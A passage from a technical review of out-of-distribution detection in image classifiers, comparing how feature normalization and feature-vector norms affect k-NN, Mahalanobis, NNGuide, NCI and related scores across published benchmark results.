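Müller and Hein's CIFAR-10 results support the suspicion that SupCon networks are an unusually hard test for raw distances. Normalization lowered the error on two SupCon ResNets by more than 60 points, from 81.77 to 18.59 and from 78.65 to 17.55. On three ordinary convolutional networks, it lowered the error by 23, 16 and 7 points. Sun and colleagues also measured their 61-point gain for k-NN on a SupCon network, so it is probably a poor guide to ordinary classifiers. The Mahalanobis results suggest that ordinary classifiers usually benefit too, but by much less.

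Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, repeated the comparison on 21 transformers and found a smaller benefit. Normalization lowered the average FPR95 from 40.4 to 37.6 but made detection worse on four of the networks. Some of the difference between the two studies may come from how they prepared their images. The same trained ViT-B/16 reached 84.5% classification accuracy in Müller and Hein's tests but 78.5% in those of Janiak and colleagues.

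### Networks that did not gain

Two of the three networks that normalization made worse in Müller and Hein's tests were the pretrained base and large ViTs trained with augreg. Their feature norms varied little, their quantile plots were nearly straight, and the norm did not correlate with the Mahalanobis distance. Normalization therefore had no problem to correct, and it worsened results by 2.6 and 2.9 points. Janiak and colleagues found almost the same losses on these networks, 3.0 and 2.9 points, even though the error rates they measured were higher overall.

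The augreg2 network in the table has the same architecture as the augreg ViT-B/16 and started from the same pretrained weights, but its developers used a different learning rate and different augmentations for the final training on ImageNet. Its norms vary widely, and normalization lowered its error by 16 points. Architecture and pretraining therefore can't explain why normalization helps augreg2 but not the augreg network. The comparison agrees with the rest of the evidence, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the norms, because the final training may have changed other things too.

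The third exception, an ordinary ResNet-50, needs a different explanation. Normalization lowered its average error from 75.5 to 65.4 on near-OOD images (NINCO and SSB-hard), which resemble ImageNet photographs, but raised it from 32.2 to 43.0 on far-OOD images (the other three sets), which look more different. ResNet-101 showed the same pattern, with error falling by 14 points on near-OOD images and rising by 6 on far-OOD images. In these networks, the norm apparently helps the raw distance detect unusual images, and normalization removes this useful information along with the harmful variation.

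Normalization is therefore most useful when norms vary a lot for reasons unrelated to whether an input is ID. It makes little difference when the norms are already regular, and it can worsen detection when the norms help separate ID from OOD inputs. A user can measure how much the norms vary using only training data, but needs OOD examples to learn whether they separate ID from OOD inputs.

Normalization need not be all or nothing. Janiak and colleagues divided each feature vector by a power of its norm:

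h / ‖h‖^β

With β = 0 the vector is unchanged, and with β = 1 it has unit length. Values in between reduce the differences in norm without removing them. At β = 0.5, for example, norms of 8 and 20 become 2.8 and 4.5. A negative β increases the differences, and a β above 1 reverses them, so the longest vectors become the shortest.

The best value of β differed widely between networks and OOD sets, and was sometimes negative. Janiak and colleagues chose β without OOD examples, based on how many directions the ID features vary in locally and how unevenly their variance is distributed within classes. This lowered the average error to 37.2, only 0.4 points below full normalization, though on the two augreg ViTs it recovered all or nearly all of the loss.

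### Direction alone does not settle performance

Normalized k-NN had an average FPR95 of 48.9 over the 44 networks, 14 points worse than normalized Mahalanobis distance and 6 points worse than the unnormalized version. Both normalized scores use only the directions of the feature vectors, so the 14-point difference must come from how they compare directions.

In Müller and Hein's results on NINCO, normalized k-NN had an average error of 61.5. A score that takes the highest cosine similarity between the test vector and a single vector for each class averaged 53.1, and the normalized Mahalanobis distance averaged 42.9. Summarizing each class by one vector thus worked better than searching among individual training images, and accounting for the covariance lowered the error by another 10 points. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, cosine similarity treats a deviation of a given angle the same in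 all directions.

Some of k-NN's deficit may come from the choice of k. Müller and Hein used k = 1,000 for every network, following Sun and colleagues, who had chosen that value for a single network. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, so the 1,000th neighbor may lie near the edge of the class or outside it. A smaller k might do better on some networks.

A Gaussian mixture is a more flexible density model, but when fitted to normalized features it had the worst average FPR95 of these scores, at 56.3. Kim and Yoon improved on the normalized Mahalanobis distance by adding the variance of a test image's distances to all the class means. This variance is high for ID images, which tend to be close to one class and far from the others, and lower for OOD images, whose distances are more alike.

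Müller and Hein found that normalization usually helps Mahalanobis distance on ordinary networks. They did not run k-NN on raw features, so their experiments don't measure how much normalization helps k-NN. It also helps the two detectors for partly different reasons. Both can give short vectors low outlier scores, but irregular norms can also distort the covariance matrix used in Mahalanobis distance, and k-NN doesn't use one.

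### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is a density model that assumes neither Gaussian classes nor a shared covariance. (The name has nothing to do with L2 normalization.) It is an invertible neural network f that learns to turn the training features into a simple distribution q, usually a Gaussian. The log-density of a feature vector h is then

log q(f(h)) + log |det ∂f/∂h|

where the second term corrects for how much f stretches or compresses space around h. A low density suggests that the input is OOD.

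In *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) trained normalizing flows on the features of three classifiers, with and without L2 normalization. The table shows the AUROC.

| Classifier | OOD set | Raw features | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 85.63 | 96.48 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.68 | 85.93 |
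| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Textures | 86.95 | 98.20 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | iNaturalist | 49.78 | 81.75 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | SUN | 60.21 | 78.61 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Places | 58.89 | 72.46 |
| Swin-T, ImageNet | Textures | 87.87 | 92.94 |
| Swin-T, ImageNet | iNaturalist | 89.27 | 92.15 |
| Swin-T, ImageNet | SUN | 82.27 | 81.96 |
| Swin-T, ImageNet | Places | 79.56 | 77.02 |

Cook and colleagues emphasize the benefit for far-OOD data, by which they mean SVHN and Textures here. This describes the transformer, Swin-T, fairly well, since normalization helped most on Textures and slightly hurt on SUN and Places. On the two ResNets, however, the AUROC rose by 11 points on SVHN and Textures and by 14 to 32 points on every other set. SVHN and Textures had less room to improve, and their gains were the largest as a share of the distance to a perfect AUROC. Normalization closed 86% of that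 gap on Textures, compared with 64% on iNaturalist.

The same ambiguity appears in Müller and Hein's averages. Normalization lowered the Mahalanobis error by 9.6 points on near-OOD images and 6.1 points on far-OOD images, but the relative reduction was larger on far-OOD images (21% against 15%). Whether normalization helps "mainly" on far-OOD data thus depends on the network and on whether one measures the absolute or relative reduction in error.

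The flow trained on raw ResNet-50 features did no better than guessing on iNaturalist, although a flow can model a density of almost any shape. Cook and colleagues attribute this to the flow giving a low density to vectors with very large norms. Because a large norm often goes with high classifier confidence, a clear photograph of a cat can have such a vector, and the detector would then flag it as OOD.

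When the researchers trained the flow on normalized features, it gave higher densities to images whose original feature vectors were long and to images that the classifier labeled correctly, although the training data included neither the norms nor the labels. In the classifier they examined, images with long feature vectors therefore tended to have more typical directions, so the normalized features retained some of the information in the norm.

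## Vector length as a sign of familiarity

The norm that L2 normalization discards is often a useful outlier signal. Many trained networks produce longer feature vectors for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, so a detector can flag images with short vectors. This idea is older than most work on k-NN detectors. Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) recount in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that face-recognition researchers had already used the norm to reject unknown people and to rate the quality of photographs. But the difference in length depends on the architecture, the layer and the training, and in some networks unfamiliar images have the longer vectors.

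### Why familiar images get longer vectors

Cross-entropy training rewards long vectors. If we leave out the constant b_c, the logit of class c is

f_c = ‖w_c‖ ‖h‖ cos θ_c

where θ_c is the angle between h and the class's weights. Lengthening h multiplies every logit, and so every difference between logits, by the same factor. Suppose there are two classes, and the correct one leads by g for each unit of length. The loss is then

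log(1 + e^(−g‖h‖))

With g = 0.5, doubling the norm from 4 to 8 cuts the loss from 0.127 to 0.018. With g = −0.5, when the vector points towards the wrong class, the same change raises the loss from 2.13 to 4.02. The loss is therefore lowest when the network gives long vectors to images it classifies reliably and short ones to images it may get wrong. *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2024) credits this argument to Vaze and colleagues.

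The other reason is that training tunes the units of h to patterns that help tell the classes apart, such as fur or wheels. In a ResNet, each unit is an average of activations across the image, after a ReLU has set the negative ones to zero. In *T2FNorm*, Regmi, Panthi and colleagues (2023) argue that an image without such patterns leaves most of the units near zero, which makes its vector short.

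Neither argument guarantees that OOD images will have short vectors. The network never sees these images in training, so training doesn't directly shorten their vectors, and a photograph of an unknown animal may still contain familiar features such as fur. The cross-entropy argument also can't be the whole explanation. When Park and colleagues trained a network with weight decay, norms fell over time, but ID images still had clearly longer vectors than OOD images.

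### A classifier hidden in the layer

Park and colleagues explain the difference by showing that the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute activations, can equal the confidence of a second, cruder classifier inside the network.

Once we know which units of a ReLU network are active for an input, the rest of the calculation is linear. The logits are therefore a matrix C times the activations of any hidden layer, with one row of C per class. For the last hidden layer, C is the weight matrix of the final layer. For earlier layers, it also depends on the input. Park and colleagues obtain the hidden classifier by replacing each entry of C with +1 if it is positive and −1 otherwise. Its logit for a class is the sum of the activations whose entry in that class's row is +1, minus the sum of those whose entry is −1.

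Suppose four units have activations 3, 2, 0 and 1. A class with the signs +, +, −, + gets a logit of 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, which is also the L1 norm. No class can get more, because no activation is negative. A class with the signs +, +, −, − gets 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, which is below the norm by twice the activation of the last unit, which counts against the class. So the norm equals the hidden classifier's highest logit when every active unit counts in favor of one class.

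Park and colleagues proved that this happens if training aligns the features closely enough with the weights of the correct class. They checked the result on a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. As training went on, the hidden classifiers became more accurate, and the gap between the norm and their highest logit shrank.

The link between confidence and familiarity is weaker. The theorem implies that OOD images have small norms only if the hidden classifier assigns them low confidence, and ordinary classifiers are often confident about unfamiliar inputs, as Hendrycks and Gimpel found with random noise. This account therefore suggests that the norm should work about as well as other confidence scores and fail on the same inputs.

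It also predicts that the norm should work whatever the labels mean. Park and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five kinds of labels:

- the real classes
- a separate class for each image
- a separate class for each image, with random alterations of the image as extra examples
- random binary labels
- the same label for every image

After training, the norm separated OOD images from the training images in every case except the last, in which the network had nothing to tell apart. With random labels, or with one unaltered image per class, the norm did not separate OOD images from new ID images. A long vector can therefore mean simply that the network has memorized an image, but it is a sign of a familiar kind of image when the classes group similar images together.

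### The negative-aware norm

The hidden classifier's logit can rise in two ways: units that favor the class can become more active, and units that count against it can become less active. A ReLU stops the second process at zero, so the L1 norm doesn't record how many units the network has switched off. Park and colleagues correct for this with the negative-aware norm:

‖h‖₁ / ‖h‖₀

Here ‖h‖₀ is the number of nonzero units, so the score is the average activation of the active units. Suppose an ID image activates 100 units at a value of 2, and an OOD image activates 200 units at a value of 1. Both have an L1 norm of 200, but the negative-aware norm is 2 for the ID image and 1 for the OOD image.

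On a SupCon ResNet-50 for ImageNet, the negative-aware norm had an average FPR95 of 31.59 over the usual four test sets, compared with 39.62 for the energy score and 44.38 for k-NN. It did much worse than k-NN on Textures (43.46 against 19.29), which Park and colleagues attribute to the overconfidence of classifiers on images very unlike their training data. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with cross-entropy, k-NN was slightly better on average, at 27.0 against 30.1. The negative-aware norm does not require a feature bank, labels or a choice of k.

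On ImageNet, nearly all of the score's ability to detect outliers came from dividing by the number of active units. The L1 norm alone had an FPR95 of 95.22 and an AUROC of 57.99, close to chance. On CIFAR-10, the L1 norm alone did far better, with an FPR95 of 43.00 and an AUROC of 92.40. The ImageNet result fits poorly with the hidden-classifier account, because the theorem describes the L1 norm.

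This result is compatible with Sun and colleagues' histograms, where ID images had larger Euclidean norms on another SupCon ResNet-50. The Euclidean norm gives more weight to large activations than the L1 norm does. In the example above, it is 20 for the ID image and 14.1 for the OOD image, although their L1 norms are equal. If ID images activate fewer units more strongly, as Park and colleagues' results suggest, the Euclidean norm can separate the two groups even when the L1 norm doesn't.

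### Measuring the norm in an earlier block

The feature vector comes from the network's last block (group of layers), which may be a poor place to measure the norm. In *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022) found that OOD images strongly activated the last block of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, so their norms overlapped with those of ID images. The two groups were much easier to separate by norm one block earlier.

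The output of a block is a feature map, which has M channels, each a grid of activations z_i(x, y) over positions in the image. For each channel, Yu and colleagues set negative values to zero and take the Euclidean norm of the grid:

a_i = √( Σ max(z_i(x, y), 0)² )

The score is the average of a_i over all channels, and a low score suggests OOD.

To choose a block without using OOD images, they cut each training image into a 3 × 3 grid of squares and shuffle them. This keeps colors and small textures but destroys the objects. For each block, they divide the original image's score by the shuffled image's score and average this ratio over the training set. They use the block with the largest average ratio. The table compares the resulting detector with the energy score by FPR95, averaged over six OOD sets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

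| Network | Trained on | Chosen block | Feature-map norm | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | second to last | 25.67 | 29.66 |
| WideResNet-28 | CIFAR-10 | second to last | 13.53 | 28.65 |
| VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | third to last | 39.34 | 46.46 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | second to last | 35.45 | 58.41 |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | last | 27.55 | 53.53 |
| MobileNetV3 | ImageNet | last | 35.64 | 61.61 |

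On average, the norm did better than the energy score on all six networks, but on ResNet-50 the energy score with clipping did better than both, at 31.43. Results varied widely between test sets. On ResNet-18, the norm wrongly accepted 7% of the house numbers in SVHN, compared with 30% for energy, but it accepted 63% of the scenes in Places365, compared with 44% for energy.

Yu and colleagues attribute this to the visual complexity of the images. Early blocks respond to edges, so a detailed image activates them strongly whether or not it contains anything familiar, and a shallow network has few later blocks to correct for this. The norm therefore partly measures visual complexity. A black square has a short vector, so a Mahalanobis detector can misclassify it as familiar, but a detector that flags short vectors catches it easily.

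The order of operations within a block also matters. An ordinary ResNet block applies batch normalization, which rescales activations using statistics from the training images, just before adding its output to its input. Yu and colleagues argue that this inflates the activations of OOD images. Moving batch normalization to the start of each sequence of operations in ResNet-18 lowered the average FPR95 of their score from 25.67 to 21.03.

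They also kept the direction of the last feature vector but replaced its norm with the score from the chosen block. On ResNet-18, this lowered the energy score's FPR95 from 29.66 to 17.59. The network's outputs thus contained good evidence about familiarity, which the last block's norm had partly obscured.

### Training on directions and scoring by length

Changing the training can also make the norm more informative. Haas and colleagues argue that long cross-entropy training makes the norm less informative because of neural collapse. In neural collapse, the feature vectors of each class converge towards a single point, and the class means become equal in length and separated by equal angles. If every class has the same norm, the norm can provide little information about individual images.

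This does not by itself imply that OOD images have the same norm. Haas and colleagues suggest that the network reaches equal norms by becoming insensitive to its input. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 350 passes through the data, the average norm was almost the same for CIFAR-10 images, house numbers, pure noise and images with shuffled pixels.

Haas and colleagues scale the feature vector h to unit length during training, before it enters the final linear layer. The loss then depends only on the direction of h, so each update tends to lengthen the vectors, as with the contrastive losses that Draganov and colleagues analyzed. Haas and colleagues suggest that images with common features take part in more of these updates and so get longer vectors. At test time, the detector measures the length of h before scaling and flags images with short vectors as outliers.

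To check the explanation, they grouped CIFAR-10 training images by final norm and added up how far each group's features had moved during training. The longest vectors had moved the most. This only weakly supports the explanation if they measured the change in the unscaled vectors, since a vector that ends up long must have moved far. But in the network without normalization, all groups had moved about equally far by the end of training.

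The table shows the AUROC of the norm for ResNet-18 networks with and without normalization during training.

| Trained on | OOD set | Ordinary training | Normalized training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 77.8 | 97.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 81.0 | 88.7 |
| German traffic signs | SVHN | 50.5 | 95.6 |
| German traffic signs | CIFAR-100 | 45.7 | 93.6 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 65.7 | 85.4 |
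| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 63.5 | 62.0 |

The norms of the ordinary networks ranged from moderately useful to slightly worse than guessing. Normalized training helped a great deal in most cases, but not on the hardest pairing, TinyImageNet against CIFAR-100. It also lowered classification accuracy from 46.5% to 39.9% on TinyImageNet, but by only about one point on CIFAR-10. A ConvNeXt trained on CIFAR-10 gained much less than the ResNets, rising from 82.1 to 88.4 on SVHN, so the benefit also depends on the architecture.

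Regmi and colleagues proposed almost the same training method at about the same time. Their method, T2FNorm, scales each vector to length 10 (1/τ, with τ = 0.1) during training and classification. To detect OOD inputs, it skips this scaling and passes the original vector, divided by τ, to the final layer. Any score based on the outputs can then reflect the vector's original length.

For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, the average norm was 6.16 for ID images and 5.43 for OOD images, a ratio of 1.13. With T2FNorm, the averages were 0.90 and 0.15, a ratio of 6.01. An earlier method that normalizes the logits instead of the features gave a ratio of 2.83. With the maximum softmax probability as the score, T2FNorm lowered the average FPR95 from 53.4 to 19.7 on CIFAR-10 and from 78.9 to 68.2 on CIFAR-100. It barely changed classification accuracy.

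The loss is the same whatever the vector's length before scaling, so it cannot have pulled the ID norm towards 1. Regmi and colleagues read the ID norm of about 0.9 as a sign that the network has learned to place ID images on a sphere of radius 1 even before scaling, but the value more likely reflects a balance between the growth of the norm and weight decay, which the training also used. The large ratio between ID and OOD norms does not depend on which explanation is right.

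### Why a useful norm can mislead a distance

Regmi and colleagues advise against normalizing when scoring because it makes OOD vectors as long as ID vectors, removing the length difference that the training created. When they normalized the vectors during scoring on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the average FPR95 rose from 19.7 to 48.66.

Softmax and k-NN scores respond to length in opposite ways, which explains why this result seems to conflict with those for k-NN. With softmax, shorter vectors get lower probabilities and are therefore scored as less familiar. Suppose an ID image and an OOD image both have directions that favor one of two classes by a logit difference of 0.5 per unit of length. Dividing the average T2FNorm norms by τ gives lengths of 9 for the ID image and 1.5 for the OOD image, so their largest softmax probabilities are 0.989 and 0.679. If we scale both vectors to length 10,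 both probabilities become 0.993 and the score can no longer separate the images.

A raw nearest-neighbor distance tends to make short vectors look familiar, because they lie close to other short vectors. In the earlier example, the cosine between the image and its neighbor was 0.9 for the ID image and 0.7 for the OOD image. Suppose each neighbor is as long as the test vector. With the norms from ordinary training, 6.16 and 5.43, the raw distances are 2.75 for the ID image and 4.21 for the OOD image, so the detector would correctly rank the ID image as more familiar. With the T2FNorm norms, the distances are 0.40 and 0.12, so it would rank the OOD image as more familiar. Training that improves the norm as a score can therefore make the raw distance less reliable.

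The reversal requires some short vectors in the feature bank. Normalized training could produce them because it makes ID norms vary widely. Haas and colleagues grouped CIFAR-10 training images by feature norm, and the groups ranged from below 10 to above 40 for a normalized network, compared with below 5 to above 9 for an ordinary one.

This makes it more plausible that raw k-NN failed on Sun and colleagues' SupCon network because the norms varied, although SupCon training scaled the vectors at a later layer than the one k-NN searched. A detector can avoid the conflict by comparing directions and using the norm separately.

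### Networks that break the pattern

Smaller OOD norms are fairly well documented for CIFAR-10. Besides the ratio from Regmi and colleagues, *GEODE* (2026) reports OOD norms of 0.836 times the ID norm for near-OOD images and 0.761 times for far-OOD images. These differences in average norm are modest, and they do not ensure good detection if the norms also vary a lot within each group.

The evidence is less consistent for larger modern networks. Müller and Hein attribute the findings of Park and colleagues mostly to simple networks and very long training. They also found on NINCO that OOD vectors can be longer than ID vectors in pretrained ImageNet networks, although many NINCO images had comparatively short vectors in SwinV2-B.

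The spread of ID norms differs even among vision transformers with the same architecture, as the augreg networks showed, and so does the skew. Both affect a detector that flags short vectors, because the shortest 5% of ID vectors set its threshold.

Haas and colleagues also object to how Park and colleagues trained their network for CIFAR-10, with 800 passes through the data and extra layers on top. Neural collapse should make norms more alike as training goes on, yet the L1 norm still had an AUROC of 92.40 after those 800 passes. The extra layers, the choice of norm or the test sets may explain this. Without an experiment that varies only the length of training, it is hard to say whether longer training makes the norm more or less informative.

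*DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) examines the activations from which the norm is computed. Each unit of h is usually the average of a grid of activations, and averaging can hide a strong response in one part of the image. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average activations differed between ID images and Textures, but the maximum activations differed more. In EfficientNet-B0, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the averages barely separated ID images from Textures, while the maximum and the standard deviation separated them clearly.

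Hassan and colleagues partly attribute the poor separation in modern networks to GELU and SiLU, smooth alternatives to ReLU that let small negative values through. Their own test of ResNet-18 networks that differed only in activation function gives this limited support. On CIFAR-10, the k-NN detector did slightly better with both alternatives, with an FPR95 of 26.86 for SiLU and 26.66 for GELU, compared with 30.43 for ReLU. On CIFAR-100, SiLU raised the FPR95 from 67.00 to 83.83, but GELU lowered it to 62.12. Other features of modern networks, such as their normalization layers or training, probably matter too.

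Their method, also called DAVIS, adds a multiple of each grid's standard deviation to its average before computing the outlier score. It lowered the average FPR95 of k-NN over five OOD sets for ImageNet from 69.14 to 37.17 on the transformer Swin-B and from 67.21 to 39.43 on ConvNeXt-B. Using the maximum instead of the average lowered FPR95 only slightly on Swin-B and raised it to 80.67 on ConvNeXt-B. The gains may not come from the norm, because adding the standard deviations also changes the vector's direction.

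## Scores that use both direction and length

The simplest way to use both direction and length is to compare directions by cosine and multiply the result by the norm. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) did this in *CSI*, which trains a network to tell each image apart from heavily altered copies of itself, such as rotated ones. The basic CSI score is

‖z‖ · max_i cos(z, z_i)

where z is the test image's vector, i runs over the training images, and the vectors are those that enter the contrastive loss. A high score suggests ID.

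Unlike a raw Euclidean distance, this product treats a short vector as unfamiliar. In the earlier example, the ID image (norm 20, cosine 0.9) scores 18 and the short OOD image (norm 8, cosine 0.7) scores 5.6. The product also detects the OOD image that L2 normalization missed (norm 8, cosine 0.95), which scores only 7.6. It fails when an OOD vector is long. An OOD image with a norm of 30 and a cosine of 0.7 scores 21 and looks more familiar than the ID image, although the normalized distance ranks the two correctly.

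Multiplying the norm by the cosine also sets their relative weight, since a 10% longer vector raises the score as much as a 10% higher cosine. If norms vary several-fold and cosines only between 0.8 and 1, differences in score will come mostly from the norm.

### Nearest neighbor guidance

Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the energy score in place of the norm. Their method, NNGuide, stores an energy score s_i with each feature vector h_i in the bank. For a test vector h, it computes s_i · cos(h, h_i) for every stored vector and averages the k largest values. This average is the guidance term, G(h). The final score is

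S(h) · G(h)

where S(h) is the energy score of the test image.

The weights s_i change which training images rank as nearest neighbors. A stored image with an energy of 12 and a cosine of 0.8 contributes 9.6, so it ranks ahead of one with an energy of 8 and a cosine of 0.95, which contributes 7.6. The search therefore favors training images that the classifier recognizes clearly and tends to leave out unusual ones.

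If energy were exactly proportional to the norm, NNGuide would amount to averaging the k largest inner products between raw feature vectors. The test vector's length doesn't affect which products are largest because it scales them all equally. Unlike raw Euclidean distance, an inner product does not make short vectors look close to each other.

Park, Jung and Teoh tested the parts of NNGuide on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, with a bank of 1% of the training images and k = 10. The table gives averages over iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures and OpenImage-O. None of the tested versions clips activations, and all compare neighbors by cosine similarity, so the k-NN baseline is equivalent to k-NN with L2 normalization.

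| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| k-NN (cosine to the k-th neighbor) | 42.73 | 90.19 |
| Average cosine to k neighbors | 43.96 | 90.71 |
| Energy | 40.01 | 90.80 |
| Energy × k-NN | 33.53 | 92.17 |
| Energy × average cosine | 36.23 | 91.81 |
| Guidance term alone | 30.31 | 91.58 |
| NNGuide (energy × guidance term) | 27.81 | 92.89 |

The plain product of energy and k-NN had a lower FPR95 than either score alone, by 6 and 9 points, so the two scores must make partly different mistakes. The guidance term alone had an even lower FPR95, although its only information about length comes from the energies of the training images, not from the test vector. Weighting the training images accounts for most of NNGuide's FPR95 improvement over k-NN (12.4 points), and multiplying by the test image's own energy adds 2.5 points. The two steps contribute about equally to the improvement in AUROC (1.4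 and 1.3 points).

The combination lowered the error of k-NN from 37.53 to 12.02 on iNaturalist, but raised it from 17.45 to 24.93 on Textures, where direction alone works well.

This ResNet-50 is probably the SupCon network on which Park, Chai and colleagues tested their negative-aware norm, because both papers report the same average FPR95 for the energy score, 39.62, over the usual four test sets. NNGuide averaged 26.86 on those sets, compared with 31.59 for the negative-aware norm. NNGuide also had a lower FPR95 than both energy and k-NN on the four other networks that Park, Jung and Teoh tested. On RegNet, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, its FPR95 was 16.53, against 24.73 for energy and 31.26 for k-NN. The gain was smaller on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, where the figures were 64.56, 66.27 and 70.07.

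### Why energy is not a clean test of length

These results don't show how much the discarded norm helps, because energy also depends on direction. When one class c has a much higher logit than the others, the energy score is close to that logit, which depends on both the vector's length and its angle to the class weights w_c. Suppose ‖w_c‖ = 1 and b_c = 0. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.5 to the class weights then has an energy of about 10, and so does a vector of length 10 that points exactly along them. Multiplying k-NN by energy therefore adds information about length and about agreement with a class, which k-NN also lacks because it ignores class labels. Park, Jung and Teoh tried four other classifier scores in place of energy, but not the norm itself.

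### Adding the norm to a direction score

Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, add the norm as a separate term. Their neural-collapse-inspired score, NCI, is

‖w_c‖ cos(w_c, h − μ) + α‖h‖₁

where c is the predicted class, μ is the mean training feature vector, and α sets the weight of the L1 norm. In neural collapse, the class means, measured from μ, line up with the classifier's weight vectors. One weight vector can then stand in for all the training examples of a class, so NCI does not need a feature bank. Liu and Qin chose α from four values using images of random noise.

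The first term depends on the length of h as well as its direction, because the score subtracts μ before taking the cosine. For example, suppose h − μ points along w_c, has the same length as μ, and is perpendicular to μ. The cosine is then 1. Halving h keeps its direction the same but lowers the cosine to 0.71.

The table shows the average FPR95 with and without the norm term, next to normalized k-NN. (These are the means of the results for the separate test sets, and a few of the printed averages differ from them slightly.)

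| Network | k-NN | NCI without norm | NCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 27.5 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 48.8 | 45.6 | 39.2 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 34.3 | 29.8 | 28.7 |
| Swin V2, ImageNet | 75.7 | 68.5 | 65.8 |

The norm term helped only on ImageNet, most of all with the ResNet-50. It made no difference on CIFAR-10, where k-NN remained clearly better. Neural collapse is stronger in CIFAR-10 networks than in ImageNet ones, so the table better fits the view of Haas and colleagues that collapse makes the norm less informative. Liu and Qin argue that collapse makes the norm useful because the wide, equal angles between class means require long vectors, but vectors at equal angles can have any length.

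Liu and Qin also added the L1 norm to normalized k-NN on the ImageNet ResNet-50. AUROC rose on all five test sets, with the average increasing from 82.43 to 85.37. (The paper gives the new average as 86.37, but its five values average 85.37.) They reported the result for the best of four weights, so the gain may be slightly overstated, but it is still good evidence that k-NN can benefit from a simple norm term.

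A test that uses the L1 norm does not isolate what L2 normalization discards, because the L1 norm depends on direction as well as length. For example, the vectors (10, 0, 0, 0) and (5, 5, 5, 5) both have a Euclidean length of 10, but their L1 norms are 10 and 20. The L1 norm equals the Euclidean norm times a factor that depends on how evenly the activations are spread over the units, and L2 normalization does not change that factor.

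In NCI, adding the Euclidean norm raised the average AUROC on the ImageNet ResNet-50 from 84.4 to 85.8, while adding the L1 norm raised it to 88.8. Most of the benefit seems to come from the spread of activations rather than the vector's length, although the four weights, spaced by factors of ten, may have suited the L1 norm better. Liu and Qin did not add the Euclidean norm to k-NN.

### Standing among other detectors

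In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores on networks trained on four small or medium-sized image datasets. For each setting, they identified the scores statistically tied with the best.

On VGG-13, a convolutional network, energy and CTM were in these leading groups most consistently. CTM compares a feature vector with a typical vector of its class by angle alone. NNGuide and NCI appeared less consistently. NNGuide did well on OOD images both close to and far from the training data. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the leading scores were mostly based on reconstruction errors, like the PCA methods of Fang and colleagues.

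A combination of direction and length is therefore competitive on convolutional networks, but it does not reliably beat a good score based on direction alone. The comparison leaves out plain k-NN, so it doesn't measure how much either method improves on k-NN. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also fitted a model to predict which scores would do well on a given network. In this model, NCI was associated with networks whose class means differ from the classifier weights, which is odd because NCI relies on the two being aligned.

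### Training the norm to depend on angle

A network can also learn to link length to direction. *GEODE* (Abrahao, 2026) proposes a training method that shortens OOD vectors according to their angle from the known classes. The method needs no OOD images because it creates synthetic vectors by shuffling each unit's values among the ID feature vectors in each batch. A synthetic vector might combine one image's response to fur with another's response to wheels.

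Let s be the largest cosine between a synthetic vector and any class mean, and r the average ID norm. The target length for that vector is

t = α s² r

and the loss includes the squared difference between its actual length and t. With α = 0.2 and r = 6, a synthetic vector with s = 0.9 has a target of 0.97, and one with s = 0.3 has a target of 0.11. A target of zero for every vector would also give flat, unconfident outputs, but Abrahao argues that it would distort distances near the classes. On CIFAR-10, GEODE also includes a term that penalizes ID vectors shorter than the average.

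The table shows results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as near-OOD images.

| Training | Energy AUROC | k-NN AUROC | k-NN FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.58 | 90.64 | 34.00 |
| GEODE without the ID-norm term | 89.83 | 91.11 | 31.02 |
| Full GEODE | 92.30 | 89.04 | 43.82 |

Full GEODE improved the energy score considerably and lowered the AUROC of k-NN by 1.6 points. Abrahao calls this loss small, but the FPR95 of k-NN rose by almost 10 points. The angle-dependent target probably did not cause the decline, because k-NN improved slightly without the ID-norm term. The versions with and without that term also used different values of α, so the term may not account for the whole decline.

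The feature norms of real OOD images fell much less than the targets suggest. In the version without the ID-norm term, they averaged 87% of the ID norm, compared with 95% in the ordinary network. (The smaller ratios quoted earlier from *GEODE* measure length from the mean feature vector rather than the origin.) GEODE also helped less on harder data. On CIFAR-100, it improved energy and k-NN detection by 0.2 points or less over ordinary training of the same duration, and on a 200-class version of ImageNet it made energy detection slightly worse.

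The k-NN baseline in these tests almost certainly uses normalized features, and the GEODE results probably do too. Abrahao's formula is a plain Euclidean distance, but the baselines come from the code of OpenOOD, a public benchmark. The AUROC and FPR95 for the ordinary network match the OpenOOD figures that Liu and Qin reprint, and Liu and Qin describe that detector as using normalized features. If both are normalized, differences in vector length cannot have changed the k-NN scores directly, and the loss must come from changes in direction that accompanied the change in length.

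### OOD features in the null space

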